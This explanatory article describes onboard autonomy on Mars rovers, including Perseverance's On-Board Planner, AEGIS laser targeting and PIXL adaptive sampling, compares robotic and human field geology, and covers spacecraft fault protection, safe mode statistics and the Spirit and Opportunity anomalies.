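"Low productivity" refers only to work on the campaign. The three postponed sols at Pahrump Hills clashed with high-priority observations of a comet passing close to Mars. The measure also doesn't fully capture quality. Pahrump Hills had the lowest share of productive sols, at 42%, yet staff generally found it the most satisfying of the three campaigns. They had surveyed the whole area first and used the results to choose places for closer study.

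The table counts whole sols, so it does not include margin, which wastes time within a sol. Gaines and colleagues estimated this loss from the rover's unused energy and idle waking time, which would have allowed another 72 hours of campaign work at Pahrump Hills, 62 at Artist's Drive and about 70 at Marias Pass, an average of roughly three hours per sol.

Better scheduling on board could recover only some of those three hours, because the ground team also ran out of time to write commands. The rover's computer had 12% less to do per sol in two-sol plans than in one-sol plans, and 15% less in three-sol plans. Scheduling could do little about most of the 32 unproductive sols.

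The three campaigns are a small sample. The researchers chose them for their driving and their use of cameras and other remote instruments, and left out campaigns in which Curiosity drilled for samples. Several of the researchers had worked in rover operations, and they did the study to guide their own work on more independent rovers. But their figure is close to the later one for Perseverance, which found that 46 to 50% of sols in that rover's first three campaigns did not move the campaign forward.

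### How the On-Board Planner builds a schedule

Work on the planner began in 2016, and Perseverance has used it since 5 October 2023, after a test campaign that started two years earlier. Operators send the rover a list of activities, with a range of possible durations and start times for each. The planner combines this list with data on the rover's battery charge, which parts are already warm, and how much data it has to store and send. It then works out when the rover should do each activity, switch on its heaters and sleep.

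The onboard planner makes a new schedule when a plan starts and whenever the rover wakes up. It also reschedules if an activity fails, if other software on the rover blocks one, or if one ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount. While the rover is awake, a timer also triggers rescheduling about once an hour. Chien (2026), in a later talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

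The planner places activities one at a time, fitting each around those already in the schedule. It doesn't backtrack, meaning it never moves an activity it has already placed to make room for another. This saves computing time, which is scarce on the rover's slow processor. A search that can undo its choices may have to try a great many combinations. Ten activities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the rover has carried out an average of about 31 per plan.

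Because the planner doesn't backtrack, the engineers could calculate an upper limit on its running time. Their analysis during development found that the time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the list makes the calculation up to about eight times as long. They could also prove that the planner always finishes.

However, the schedule may not be the best possible. If the planner fills the warm hours around noon with a task that could have run at any time, a later task that needs the warmth may no longer fit. On some sols, the people writing the list therefore have to consider the order in which the planner will place the activities.

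Scheduling a heater is a circular problem because heating takes longer in the cold of the morning, so the start time depends on the heating time, which itself depends on the start time. An earlier design solved this by calculating successively closer approximations. The engineers replaced that with a table of heating times, which the planner uses in reverse, looking up when a part has to be warm to find when the heater must go on. Activities that use the same heated parts can share one warm-up, which saves energy if they are close together in time.

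Better timing can also improve the measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for organic compounds, has a minimum operating temperature and a slightly different ideal temperature. When start times were fixed, people allowed for a cold day and a slow heater, so the instrument was often warmer than ideal when it started work. The planner can start the heater later if the day is warmer than forecast, or start the measurement earlier if the instrument is ready and the people who requested the measurement have allowed its time to change.

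The planner also has to schedule naps, because the battery runs down whenever the rover is awake. Most activities need the main computer, so the naps have to fit between them. If a task ends early, the rover can start the next one sooner and take a longer nap afterwards, or use the energy for something else.

Plans still include some margin. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of freedom in its start time, the planning software on Earth, COCPIT, adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This uses more energy because the rover wakes up sooner and keeps its parts warm for longer. People also have to protect activities that can't wait. For example, if a drive has to start by a certain time, they set a cutoff for the pictures before it in case they run long. A tightly packed schedule wastes less time, but a delay is more likely to affect later activities.

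### What the planner has gained

By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. In that time the rover carried out 11,864 activities, drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. The team went back to fixed times only for solar conjunction. By December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans covering more than 700 sols.

These totals are good evidence that the planner is reliable in daily use, but little evidence of how much it helps, since the rover would also have driven and drilled under the old system. Optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy left over, are better evidence of its benefit. In interviews for the 2016 study, Curiosity's staff had suggested letting the rover insert extra work in this way.

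Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319 in early November 2024. The rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities that people had requested outright. The 96% partly reflects how people choose the options. If they list only small tasks that will almost certainly fit, nearly all will succeed, so a rate this high may mean that they could ask for more. The 7.7% is based on the number of activities, so a quick picture may count as much as a long measurement.

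The count may also miss the planner's main benefit. Energy saved on one sol can carry over to the next, but only until the battery is full. Chien sees more value in reducing the number of "recharge" sols, on which the rover does little except refill its battery, so that a sequence of scientific work lasting many sols finishes sooner. He gives no figure for this.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. This is larger than the 7.7% but plausible. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because "productivity" could refer to activities, data or the number of sols needed to finish a campaign.

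Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) helped build the planner they evaluate in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, which reports that idle time has fallen significantly. They know the data better than anyone, but a before-and-after comparison leaves them many choices in the analysis because the terrain, the season and the scientific work all changed after October 2023. It would be more convincing if people who had no part in the planner repeated the earlier count of sols that moved a campaign forward.

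### Why a test rover gained far more

In 2018 JPL tested a much more independent system, the Self-Reliant Rover, on a research rover in the Mars Yard, JPL's outdoor test area. Russino, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *Pathogen*, report that it finished a simulated survey in 6 sols, about 80% fewer than the 28 they estimated a rover run like Curiosity would have needed.

Three planetary scientists from Curiosity's mission took part. They used a labelled overhead view to choose places to survey, and met the engineers three times to set goals and see results. Between meetings the rover worked alone. It changed the order of its visits several times because it had received new goals, its cameras had found rocks worth examining further, or a drive was taking longer than expected. The scientists would sometimes have chosen different observations, but they concluded that the rover had surveyed every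 location well enough.

The results differ mostly because the systems take over different decisions. The On-Board Planner mainly chooses when activities happen. According to JPL, the Self-Reliant Rover could also pick out rocks that matched the scientists' descriptions, recognise slippery ground from its texture, diagnose why a drive had stopped and work out its position on a map.

Of Curiosity's 32 unproductive sols, 25 went to extra drives or to waiting for data after a drive. A rover that can choose targets on arrival and resume a stopped drive could recover many of those sols, because these are the decisions Curiosity most often had to wait for. A scheduler recovers minutes and hours within each sol.

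Its planner also searched more thoroughly, comparing many partial plans and improving the best one, whereas the On-Board Planner builds a single schedule without revisiting earlier choices. In one test with ten targets, it had a plan for reaching six of them after 10 seconds. After 30 seconds it had a plan for reaching all ten in 7 sols, and after two minutes it had cut that to 5 sols.

The 80% is still a poor forecast for Mars. Nobody ran the comparison rover, so its 28 sols are an estimate that depends on assumptions. Russino and colleagues assumed that it could survey at most one location between contacts with its operators, and would need further contacts to get around sand. They also used the irregular passes of the MAVEN orbiter, which often leave the operators without fresh data when they have to plan. An autonomous rover's advantage grows when operators have fewer chances to send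 commands.

The software was also a prototype. When it hit a problem, the engineers could restart it from a saved point, and the published result combines several such runs. On Mars, some of those problems would have wasted sols or ended the survey. The system also could not recognise an impossible goal, so if a target lay in the middle of a sand bowl, it could keep making new plans to reach it.

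The test rover was compared with Curiosity, and Perseverance already has some of the abilities that gave the test rover its advantage. It steers around rocks much faster than Curiosity, and since February 2026 it has been able to find its position on a map. Perseverance must therefore have less than the full 80% left to gain, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Who chooses the goals

Even the Self-Reliant Rover worked toward goals set by people, who gave each target a numerical value. Its planner searched for the plan with the highest total. In one test there was time for only some of the targets, and when the engineers added one worth 200 points, the planner dropped another worth 100 to reach it. Deciding that one outcrop is worth twice as much as another takes a geologist's judgement about what the rocks might show.

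The scientists in the Mars Yard had to tell the rover exactly where to stand and which way to face, and would have preferred to name an area and let it find the best view. But they wanted more influence over the order of its visits, so that data from the most important places would arrive first and they would have more time to study it.

On Perseverance, people specify more of the work. The rover's On-Board Planner can move an activity or skip an optional one, but it chooses only among activities that scientists and engineers have requested. In July 2024 the rover took a core from a rock called Cheyava Falls, which may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. People had picked the rock, and the planner scheduled the work as part of a three-sol plan.

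People's goals can also keep a rover in one area when it could easily move on. In August 2026, Perseverance was about 200 metres short of the distance record, and AutoNav could have covered that in a single drive. Verma writes that the rover was in an area of great scientific interest, so it made only short drives to grind into ancient outcrops and study them up close. It broke the record two months later, after finishing that work.

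## Choosing targets and handling rock, compared with a geologist on site

People choose most of the rocks that a Mars rover studies, and they can choose only from ground the rover has already photographed. After a drive, the rover often has hours of daylight left in a place that no scientist has seen yet. Since 2016, software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) has used some of that time to pick rocks for the rover to study without waiting for instructions from Earth.

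### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS first chose camera targets on the Opportunity rover, but it now mainly chooses targets for laser instruments. Curiosity's ChemCam fires at rocks up to 7 metres away, turns a speck of the surface into glowing gas and identifies the chemical elements from the light. Perseverance carries a successor, SuperCam. ChemCam's laser spot is usually less than a millimetre across, so its aim matters a great deal. Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired at a fixed angle after a drive, and about half the time it hit soil, according to JPL's Raymond Francis in the lab's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

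Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, describe how the software, which they helped to develop, finds something better:

1. The rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras.
2. A program called Rockster looks for sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines. Each outline is a candidate.
3. AEGIS measures each candidate's brightness, size, shape and distance.
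4. It discards candidates that are too small, too far away or unsafe to shoot at.
5. It ranks the rest by how closely they match a profile that scientists have set.
6. It points the laser at the centre of the best match and fires.

According to JPL, a run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on the rover's slow processor. The fourth step includes safety checks because the laser could damage the rover, and sunlight entering the telescope could damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore excludes targets near the Sun or in line with any part of the rover, based on the actual position of the arm and suspension. If the wheels or the arm move before the laser fires, the rover drops the target.

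AEGIS cannot identify bedrock directly, so its standard profile on Perseverance selects pale outlines, because bedrock is usually paler than the loose soil around it. This works well in most places, but *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that where rocks are few, small and dark, AEGIS sometimes picks a pale patch of soil between them. Once, an AutoNav drive ended on a slope with the camera facing west and the Sun in the picture. AEGIS found few outlines, could not estimate their distances reliably and chose no target. The planners avoided a repeat by pointing the camera away from the west on later sols.

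AEGIS can also correct the aim when people have chosen the target. The mast's pointing can be off by about 2 milliradians, or a centimetre at 5 metres, and many mineral veins are less than 5 millimetres wide. The software finds the vein in a picture taken through the instrument's telescope and adjusts the pointing. Curiosity's team needed this only twice in the first year.

### How well it chooses

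*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) evaluates the software's first year of routine use on Curiosity. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, all on new ground, AEGIS selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. Over roughly the first four years, JPL puts the success rate at more than 86%, against less than 20% for blind pointing.

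These are good results, but the baseline is a laser fired blindly, and a geologist would be a much stronger one. The percentages also measure only how often AEGIS found what people had requested. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI for Science in Space* that this is different from accuracy in making discoveries. If the profile specifies pale bedrock, hitting pale bedrock counts as a success, even when the most informative thing in view is a dark pebble.

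Published figures differ on how much extra data AEGIS brought. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) gives a rise from 256 to 327 "collections" per sol, which must mean laser shots, since no rover measures hundreds of rocks a day. JPL gives a rise from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol and calls it 25%, though those figures work out to 22%.

A SuperCam target typically takes 300 shots. If ChemCam uses about as many, the gain amounts to one extra rock every four or five sols. Curiosity used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, according to Space.com's *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. That is about once every six sols, which roughly fits the estimate. Curiosity has kept up that pace, with 596 targets by 11 May 2026. Perseverance had reached 293 by the same date.

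Perseverance has relied on AEGIS most while travelling. Over 83 sols in spring 2024, it drove 2.44 kilometres to Bright Angel, and SuperCam measured 112 targets on the way. Francis and colleagues report that people chose half of them and AEGIS chose the other half. Most of those sols fell in the two months without AutoNav, when people steered the rover. AEGIS chose so many targets mainly because long drives left little time to measure people's targets before the rover set off.

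### Recognising and noticing

Some of the rocks that AEGIS picked had unusual chemistry. One had the highest concentration of chlorine that ChemCam had ever measured, and another gave Perseverance its first sign of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater. AEGIS could not have chosen them for their chemistry, because it selected rocks only by appearance. Scientists on Earth noticed what was unusual in the data, and they planned further measurements because of the chlorine. AEGIS helped by giving them data on more rocks.

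PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, adjusts its scan to the chemistry it measures. It scans an area about the size of a fingernail overnight, stopping for 10 seconds at each of several thousand points, and can stay longer where it detects something of interest. In *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024) believe this is the first time a spacecraft on another planet has made decisions by analysing composition in real time.

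After each measurement, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, which stand for the strength of the signal in 22 bands. It then compares this list, *p*, with as many as 32 rules from Earth. Most rules are also lists of 22 numbers. For a rule *w*, the software adds up the products of matching entries, written *w · p*, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

(*w · p*) / (|*w*| |*p*|)

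The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and PIXL takes a longer measurement when the result exceeds the rule's threshold. Doubling every number in *p* would not change the result, so a rule depends on the proportions of the elements, not on the overall strength of the signal.

A long measurement lasts 40 seconds instead of the usual 10, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio because the ratio grows with the square root of the measuring time. A common scan has 2,337 points and takes about ten hours, including 22.5 minutes for long measurements. That is enough to give 45 points, just under 2% of them, the extra 30 seconds. Doing the same for every point would add more than 19 hours.

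According to Wang and colleagues, the longer measurements changed some estimates of the composition of phosphate minerals and removed false detections of zinc and yttrium, but helped little with carbonates. Many of the measurements made under the copper rule were triggered by diffraction, in which X-rays scattered by a crystal into the detector produce a signal like that of an element. PIXL could also use up its allowance before the scan reached the most interesting part of the rock.

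NASA had already connected this kind of detection to planning in the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on EO-1, a satellite in Earth orbit. Software searched new pictures for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, a planner called CASPER could rearrange the schedule so that the satellite looked again on a later pass. *Autonomy & Automation in Deep Space Mission Operations* (Chung, 2023) classes the experiment and the On-Board Planner as autonomy of a whole system, and AEGIS as autonomy of a single function. EO-1 could do more than AEGIS in response to what it found, but people had still decided in advance what counted as an event.

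AEGIS, PIXL and EO-1 all recognise things that match a description. Noticing something nobody expected is harder, because it requires knowing what is normal and judging which departures from it matter. Software can flag unusual readings, but as PIXL's copper rule shows, an odd spectrum may come from a new mineral, a crystal at an awkward angle or a badly placed instrument, and each calls for a different response.

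Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in field trials on Earth with a rover called Zoë. Its software kept a map of competing geological explanations, updated it from the rover's measurements and used it to decide where to look next. During the first season, the rover repeatedly found kaolinite, a clay mineral that can form through the action of hot water or through ordinary weathering in soil. People had left weathering out of the software's table of interpretations. The software could not detect the omission, so it kept concluding that hot water had formed the clay. According to the researchers who ran the trial, another exchange with the scientists would have exposed the gap.

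### Why people still direct the drill

A bad choice of laser target usually wastes a few minutes. Drilling is riskier because the rover pushes hard against rock of unknown strength and cannot undo the changes it makes.

Perseverance's first attempt to take a core, in August 2021, produced an empty tube. The drill worked as commanded, but the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, *Planetary Exploration 3.0*). The rover had no check for whether the tube held a core, so it sealed the tube without reporting a fault. The tube contains only Martian air, and the mission now counts it as its one atmospheric sample. For the next core, the team added a pause so that people could check pictures of the open tube before the rover sealed it.

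The heat probe on NASA's InSight lander also failed because of the ground. The probe was a 40-centimetre spike with a hammer inside, which its German builders wanted to burrow as deep as 5 metres. It needed soil to grip its sides, or it would bounce in place. It started hammering in February 2019 and got stuck almost at once. The team tried pressing on the probe and the soil around it with the scoop on the lander's arm, but gave up in January 2021 with the top of the spike only just below the surface. Ono and colleagues attribute the failure to soil that probably held together less well than expected. In 2021 NASA gave nearly the opposite explanation, that the soil clumped together and so did not fall in around the spike. In both accounts the probe had too little friction, and no picture of the surface could have shown this beforehand.

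Even moving the arm can cause trouble. In December 2021, Perseverance's arm stopped while leaving its travel position because the sideways force was one newton over the limit, about the weight of a small apple. Engineers found that the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature. They raised the limit, but the arm stopped twice more in 2024, so they worked out a separate limit for that position. Maimone and colleagues call these stops "nuisance faults" because nothing was about to break, a judgment that required people who knew how much load the structure could bear.

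Clearances are also tight. In February 2025, Perseverance drilled a core called Green Gardens, and scientists wanted to examine the powder around the hole with the SHERLOC instrument, hoping that material from deeper in the rock would show less radiation damage. The powder had piled up in a cone, typically about 3 centimetres high, around a hole 2.7 centimetres wide. SHERLOC's focusing mechanism had failed a year earlier, so the arm had to hold the instrument within half a millimetre of the right distance. The arm also had to keep SHERLOC square to the surface, but tilting it to match the side of the cone could have driven other parts of the bulky tool head into the ground.

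The engineers solved the problem with the arm's contact sensor, a plate nearly 8 centimetres across with switches behind it, built to detect contact with the ground. On 20 February they had the rover press the plate onto the powder twice, once over the hole and once about 3 centimetres downhill, leaving a fairly flat patch. They chose the exact spot from close-up pictures, which cut the sideways uncertainty from 27.8 to 5.4 millimetres, and marked off the area around the hole. The rover measured the remaining distance itself by focusing a camera just before it placed SHERLOC on 22 February. It got its first measurement of drill cuttings six sols after taking the core.

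The rover carried out every movement alone, including the last distance measurement, but people came up with the idea of using its touch sensor to flatten powder. The On-Board Planner could not have found this solution because nobody had listed flattening powder as one of the sensor's uses.

People also decide which risks are worth taking. Before drilling or grinding, they check pictures for pebbles, loose soil and uneven surfaces that might make the drill's two stabilizing prongs slip. In March 2025 the scientists badly wanted to grind into a rock called Great Mountain, so the team went ahead even though its surface was rougher than the guidelines allow. The prongs slipped, and the rover stopped before it had made a usable patch. In July the team tried grinding a rock called Drakes Point, which was small enough to roll, after judging that it could stop the work but would not damage the rover.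 The rock crept across the ground until the rover stopped with a fault, but by then the patch was deep enough to study. Recovering from such a stop often takes a sol or more, so the choice depends on how much the scientists value the rock.

People supervise contact work closely because a mistake can ruin the sample or the tool. Distance cannot be the main reason, since a signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds and people were still closely involved when China's Chang'e-5 collected samples there in 2020. Its operators reconstructed and simulated the sampling area on Earth to guide the work, according to Wang and colleagues.

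### The argument from Apollo

A geologist on site could have tapped Perseverance's first rock with a hammer, heard that it was soft and moved to another. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck, University of London, argues more broadly for sending people in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012). He compares what astronauts and robots have achieved, relying mostly on the Apollo landings.

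The two Apollo 17 astronauts covered about 36 kilometres in three days in December 1972. When Crawford wrote, Opportunity had driven a little over 34 kilometres in eight years. Robots have become faster since then, but Perseverance's commanded distance reached 36.9 kilometres only on 28 May 2025, more than four years after it landed.

The difference in samples was even larger. Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, while three robotic Soviet craft returned about a third of a kilogram, less than a thousandth as much. China's Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 have since added about 1.7 and 1.9 kilograms, so the Apollo total is now roughly 100 times the robotic one. Perseverance had sealed 25 rock cores by December 2025, but all are still on Mars.

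Crawford also counts scientific publications, and finds that Apollo produced far more than the robotic missions he compares it with. The total keeps growing because laboratories can study the samples again with each new instrument. Publication count is the weakest of his measures, because it favours older missions and because much of the difference comes from having rocks on Earth, whether astronauts or robots collected them. But a crewed spacecraft has to come home anyway, which makes it easier to bring back a lot of rock.

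He cites field tests by Kelly Snook and colleagues at Haughton crater in the Canadian Arctic, which compared people and robots on the same ground. The team concluded in 2007 that people would do 10 to 100 times as much exploration per hour as robots controlled from Earth. Steven Squyres, who led the science team for Spirit and Opportunity, wrote that a person could do in less than a minute most of what a rover does on a perfect sol.

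On Apollo 17, Harrison Schmitt, the only geologist to have walked on the Moon, noticed that his boots had scuffed up orange soil beside a small crater. Nobody had asked the crew to look for orange soil, but he and Eugene Cernan dug a trench and took samples before driving on. The soil turned out to be tiny beads of volcanic glass. A rover could have photographed the same patch, but it would probably have driven past before anyone on Earth saw the picture.

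### Cost, time and danger

Productivity per hour is the measure that most favours people over rovers, but rovers can work for much longer. The six Apollo landings gave their crews a total of about twelve and a half days on the Moon, while Curiosity has been working on Mars since 2012. A rover can observe dust and weather through many seasons, and its team can spend weeks thinking about a result and then send the rover back for another look.

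Robots are also much cheaper. The Planetary Society estimates that Apollo cost about $257 billion in 2020 dollars and Perseverance about $2.7 billion. Apollo's three lunar cars drove about 90 kilometres in total, twice as far as Perseverance has driven. Each kilometre on the Moon therefore cost dozens of times as much as one on Mars, although neither programme existed to cover distance. Crawford objects to simple cost comparisons because the United States paid for Apollo mainly for political reasons and added the science to a programme it would have funded anyway. This supports his case when a government has already decided to send people, but it gives little reason to send them for the science alone.

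When a rover gets stuck or falls silent, the mission loses a machine. Sending a crew puts lives at risk, so planners would have to keep astronauts away from places where they might accept the loss of a robot. Astronauts can repair equipment as well as use it, but providing them with air, water, shelter and a way home also takes far more equipment.

A fair comparison would give a geologist and a rover the same ground, the same question and equivalent instruments, and would hold either time or budget equal. The geologist should win easily given equal hours, but the budget for a short human stay could keep robots on the surface for years or send them to several sites. Both comparisons are legitimate, but people often present the result of one as if it settled the other. Either comparison should also count the support staff, including those who plan a rover's next sol or talk an astronaut through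 a repair.

The Zoë trials came closer than Apollo to a controlled comparison. People directed some surveys, the rover directed others, and in the rest the rover worked with someone playing an astronaut. The rover collected more data per command cycle when it directed its own exploration. But the same scientists took part in all the scenarios, so they carried knowledge from one to the next. Some measurements came from hand-held instruments, and operational problems forced the researchers to simulate some of the meetings between rover and astronaut.

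Separate teams would remove one of these problems. Wang and colleagues add that, in a test of how well software chooses targets, the human experts should get the same pictures and the same time to decide, and no data that arrived later. Researchers should then score the geological conclusions against an independent survey of the site. Counting measurements would have overstated Zoë's performance in its first season, when it was collecting plenty of data but misreading the clay.

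## Faults, safe mode and recovery

A spacecraft whose solar panels turn away from the Sun can run out of power within hours, perhaps before anyone on Earth knows. Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, onboard rules that detect a problem and start a prepared response without waiting for people.

### From alarm to safe mode

Fault protection starts with a monitor, which compares a measurement, such as temperature or battery voltage, with a threshold set by engineers. One odd reading may be noise, so the measurement often has to stay past the threshold for several readings in a row. The software then runs a prepared response, which might switch off an overheating instrument, restart a computer or change to a backup radio. Many spacecraft also have a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as broken and tries other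 radios and antennas.

If the response does not solve the problem, or if the problem is serious enough, the spacecraft enters safe mode. While it waits for operators to intervene, it switches off nonessential equipment and points in a direction that gives it enough power, a stable temperature and contact with Earth (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*).

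Safe mode works against faults that nobody foresaw because it requires no diagnosis. It maintains power, warmth and a radio link, which keep a spacecraft alive whatever has broken. Waiting also carries little risk in most of deep space, because a probe coasting between planets has little to hit and stays on course even if its computer does nothing useful for a week.

### How often it happens and what it costs

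In 2018 Travis Imken of JPL and colleagues presented a database of 240 safe mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted statistical curves to the data and found an average of 245 days between events and an average recovery time of about 56 hours. Roughly 72% of recoveries took three days or less. A more flexible curve fitted the recovery times better and put about 5% of recoveries in a separate group that took around nine days.

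Signal delay accounts for little of this. People need most of the time to collect data, find the cause and agree on a remedy.

If an event occurs every 245 days on average, a six-year mission will have about nine. At 56 hours each, they take up 21 days. The 56 hours leave out two delays that Pujari and colleagues add separately. If operators on Earth listen to the spacecraft only every three days, they take 1.5 days on average to notice the fault, and restoring normal operations takes another 12 hours.

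| Six-year mission | Per event | Total lost | Share of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery alone | 2.3 days | 21 days | 1.0% |
| With discovery and restart | 4.3 days | 39 days | 1.8% |
| Bad luck (99.7th percentile) | varies | 82 days | 3.7% |

The first two rows are calculated from the averages. The last comes from a million simulated missions of a proposed Mars orbiter, of which only 0.3% lost more than 82 days. For most missions, safe mode is a minor cause of lost time. Even an 82-day loss is small compared with the roughly half of Curiosity's and Perseverance's sols that did not advance their campaigns.

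The database has gaps that probably make recovery look easier than it is. It leaves out safe modes that set off further safe modes, and a spacecraft that never recovers has no recovery time to record. It covers three Mars landers only during their flight to Mars, so it is a poor guide to rovers on the ground. Spacecraft also differ a great deal in how often they enter safe mode. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that Cassini had entered safe mode only six times in its first 13 years, which is about once every 26 months.

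Faults are also somewhat more likely soon after launch or a previous fault. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, compares this to "infant mortality" in machines, where weak parts fail early. On the fitted curve, the daily risk ten days after an event is about 1.6 times the risk after 300 days.

### When waiting does harm

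Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, use "time to criticality", the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment it critically affects operations if no person steps in. They apply it to ships that stand empty in Mars orbit while their crews are on the surface, but it works for any spacecraft. If the time to criticality is longer than people need to notice and respond, the spacecraft can safely wait for them. People typically need days, so the spacecraft itself must handle a fault that does its damage within hours. Designers can also lengthen the time to criticality, for example with a larger battery.

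The harm a fault does can depend on when it happens. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, because of a timing problem in its commands. Its team recovered it in time and lost only a little data, according to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, but the spacecraft had flown for nine years and could not have made a second pass. Juno entered safe mode in April 2025 during its 71st close approach to Jupiter, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). Because Juno orbits Jupiter, it could try again about a month later.

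Ion engines push so gently that they have to run for weeks or months, and safe mode switches them off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) points out that such a "missed thrust event" can make a mission miss its target if too little time or fuel remains to make up the lost thrust. In an example from *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025), the longest unbroken stretch of thrust lasts about 276 days. The curve that Pujari and colleagues fitted gives about a 69% chance of at least one safe mode in that time.

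Planners therefore have to expect interruptions and choose a course that survives them. To plan for this, *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) models a spacecraft that switches at random between full control and none. It assumes the same risk of failure every day, which is slightly too simple given the pattern Pujari found, but close enough for planning. Landing leaves even less margin for interruptions, because a descending craft cannot stop and wait.

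### Spirit's reboot loop

The Spirit rover was receiving the day's commands on 21 January 2004, its 18th sol on Mars, when its signal became patchy and then stopped 14 minutes early. Reeves and Neilson write in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* that their team at JPL first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

The rover was repeatedly restarting its computer, as its software was designed to do after any severe error. The software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, so that people had time to send commands. It also loaded a different stored copy of itself each time in case one was damaged. A restart clears many faults, but this one came from the file system on the rover's flash memory, which the software opened every time it started.

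The team had very little data, so it had to work from what the rover did and did not send:

- Spirit answered some commands with a plain radio tone, so it could still hear Earth.
- An orbiter picked up its signal at the scheduled time, but with no data in it. The clock and the radio were working, and the computer was not passing anything to the radio.
- When some readings arrived on the third day, they showed many restarts. The battery was lower and the electronics warmer than predicted, so the rover had probably been awake all night.
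- Fresh readings came through, but no recorded ones. The rover kept its recordings in flash memory, so it was apparently unable to read them.
- Several copies of the software had failed in the same way, which made a damaged copy unlikely.

As a test, the engineers also ordered the rover to shut down, and 50 minutes later they told it to send a tone. A rover that had shut down could not have replied, so the tone's arrival confirmed that the shutdown had failed.

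On the fourth day the team sent what they called the "crippled" command, which told Spirit's software to start without the flash file system. It worked, and the rover could finally shut down properly. By then the battery had run so low overnight that a circuit on the charging board had disconnected it from the electronics, turning the rover off after both the software and the team had failed to do so. Spirit went back to science on sol 33.

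Route Fifty's *Flash* (2004) explains that the file system needed more working memory than the computer had available. Reeves and Neilson blame a design error in the file system, made worse by two wrong settings. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly (2004)* (2004) identifies the settings as the main cause.

In the Southeast Missourian's *Rebooting on Mars*, Reeves said that during the design "we anticipated that we might get into a situation like this". The designers had therefore built a command to start the rover without its flash memory. They had not foreseen what would make the command necessary, so people had to work out that it was needed. Now that the failure is known, it would be easy to write a rule that starts a rover without flash memory after several failed restarts.

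Curiosity had a related problem in early 2013, about six months after landing. Errors in its flash memory kept the main computer from turning off to recharge the batteries. The rover carried a complete spare computer, and according to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, controllers on Earth commanded the switch to it.

### Stuck in sand

Fault protection can respond only to what it measures. On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was on a planned drive of about 90 metres when it ran into a sand ripple roughly 30 centimetres high, which the team later named Purgatory. Visual odometry was slow on that rover, and the drivers had not switched it on. The rover estimated its progress from wheel rotation, so its distance estimate kept increasing while its wheels dug into the sand.

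Engineers at JPL mixed a sand that behaved like the ripple, buried a test rover in it and tried various ways out. Driving the rover straight back the way it had come worked best. Its wheels slipped almost completely, but it gained a little ground without sinking further. On Mars, Opportunity turned its wheels enough to cover 192 metres before it had moved one metre. It came free on 4 June, after 39 sols.

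A slip limit would have ended that attempt at once. The software could have measured the slip if commanded to, but it could not have determined that slipping by more than 99% was acceptable in this sand and in this direction. People learned that from the test rover, and they checked pictures from Mars after each short attempt. Based on their diagnosis, the drivers later had the rover check for slip at intervals using visual odometry and stop if there was too much.

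Spirit was less lucky in spring 2009, when it broke through a firm-looking crust into loose sand. It was driving backwards because its right front wheel had stopped working three years earlier. The team stopped driving in May and spent months on tests. To find out whether the rover was resting on a rock, they reached beneath it with the microscope camera on its arm, since no other camera could see the underside. The camera was built to focus on objects a few centimetres away, so the pictures were badly blurred, but they showed a pointed rock that seemed to touch or nearly touch the rover's belly.

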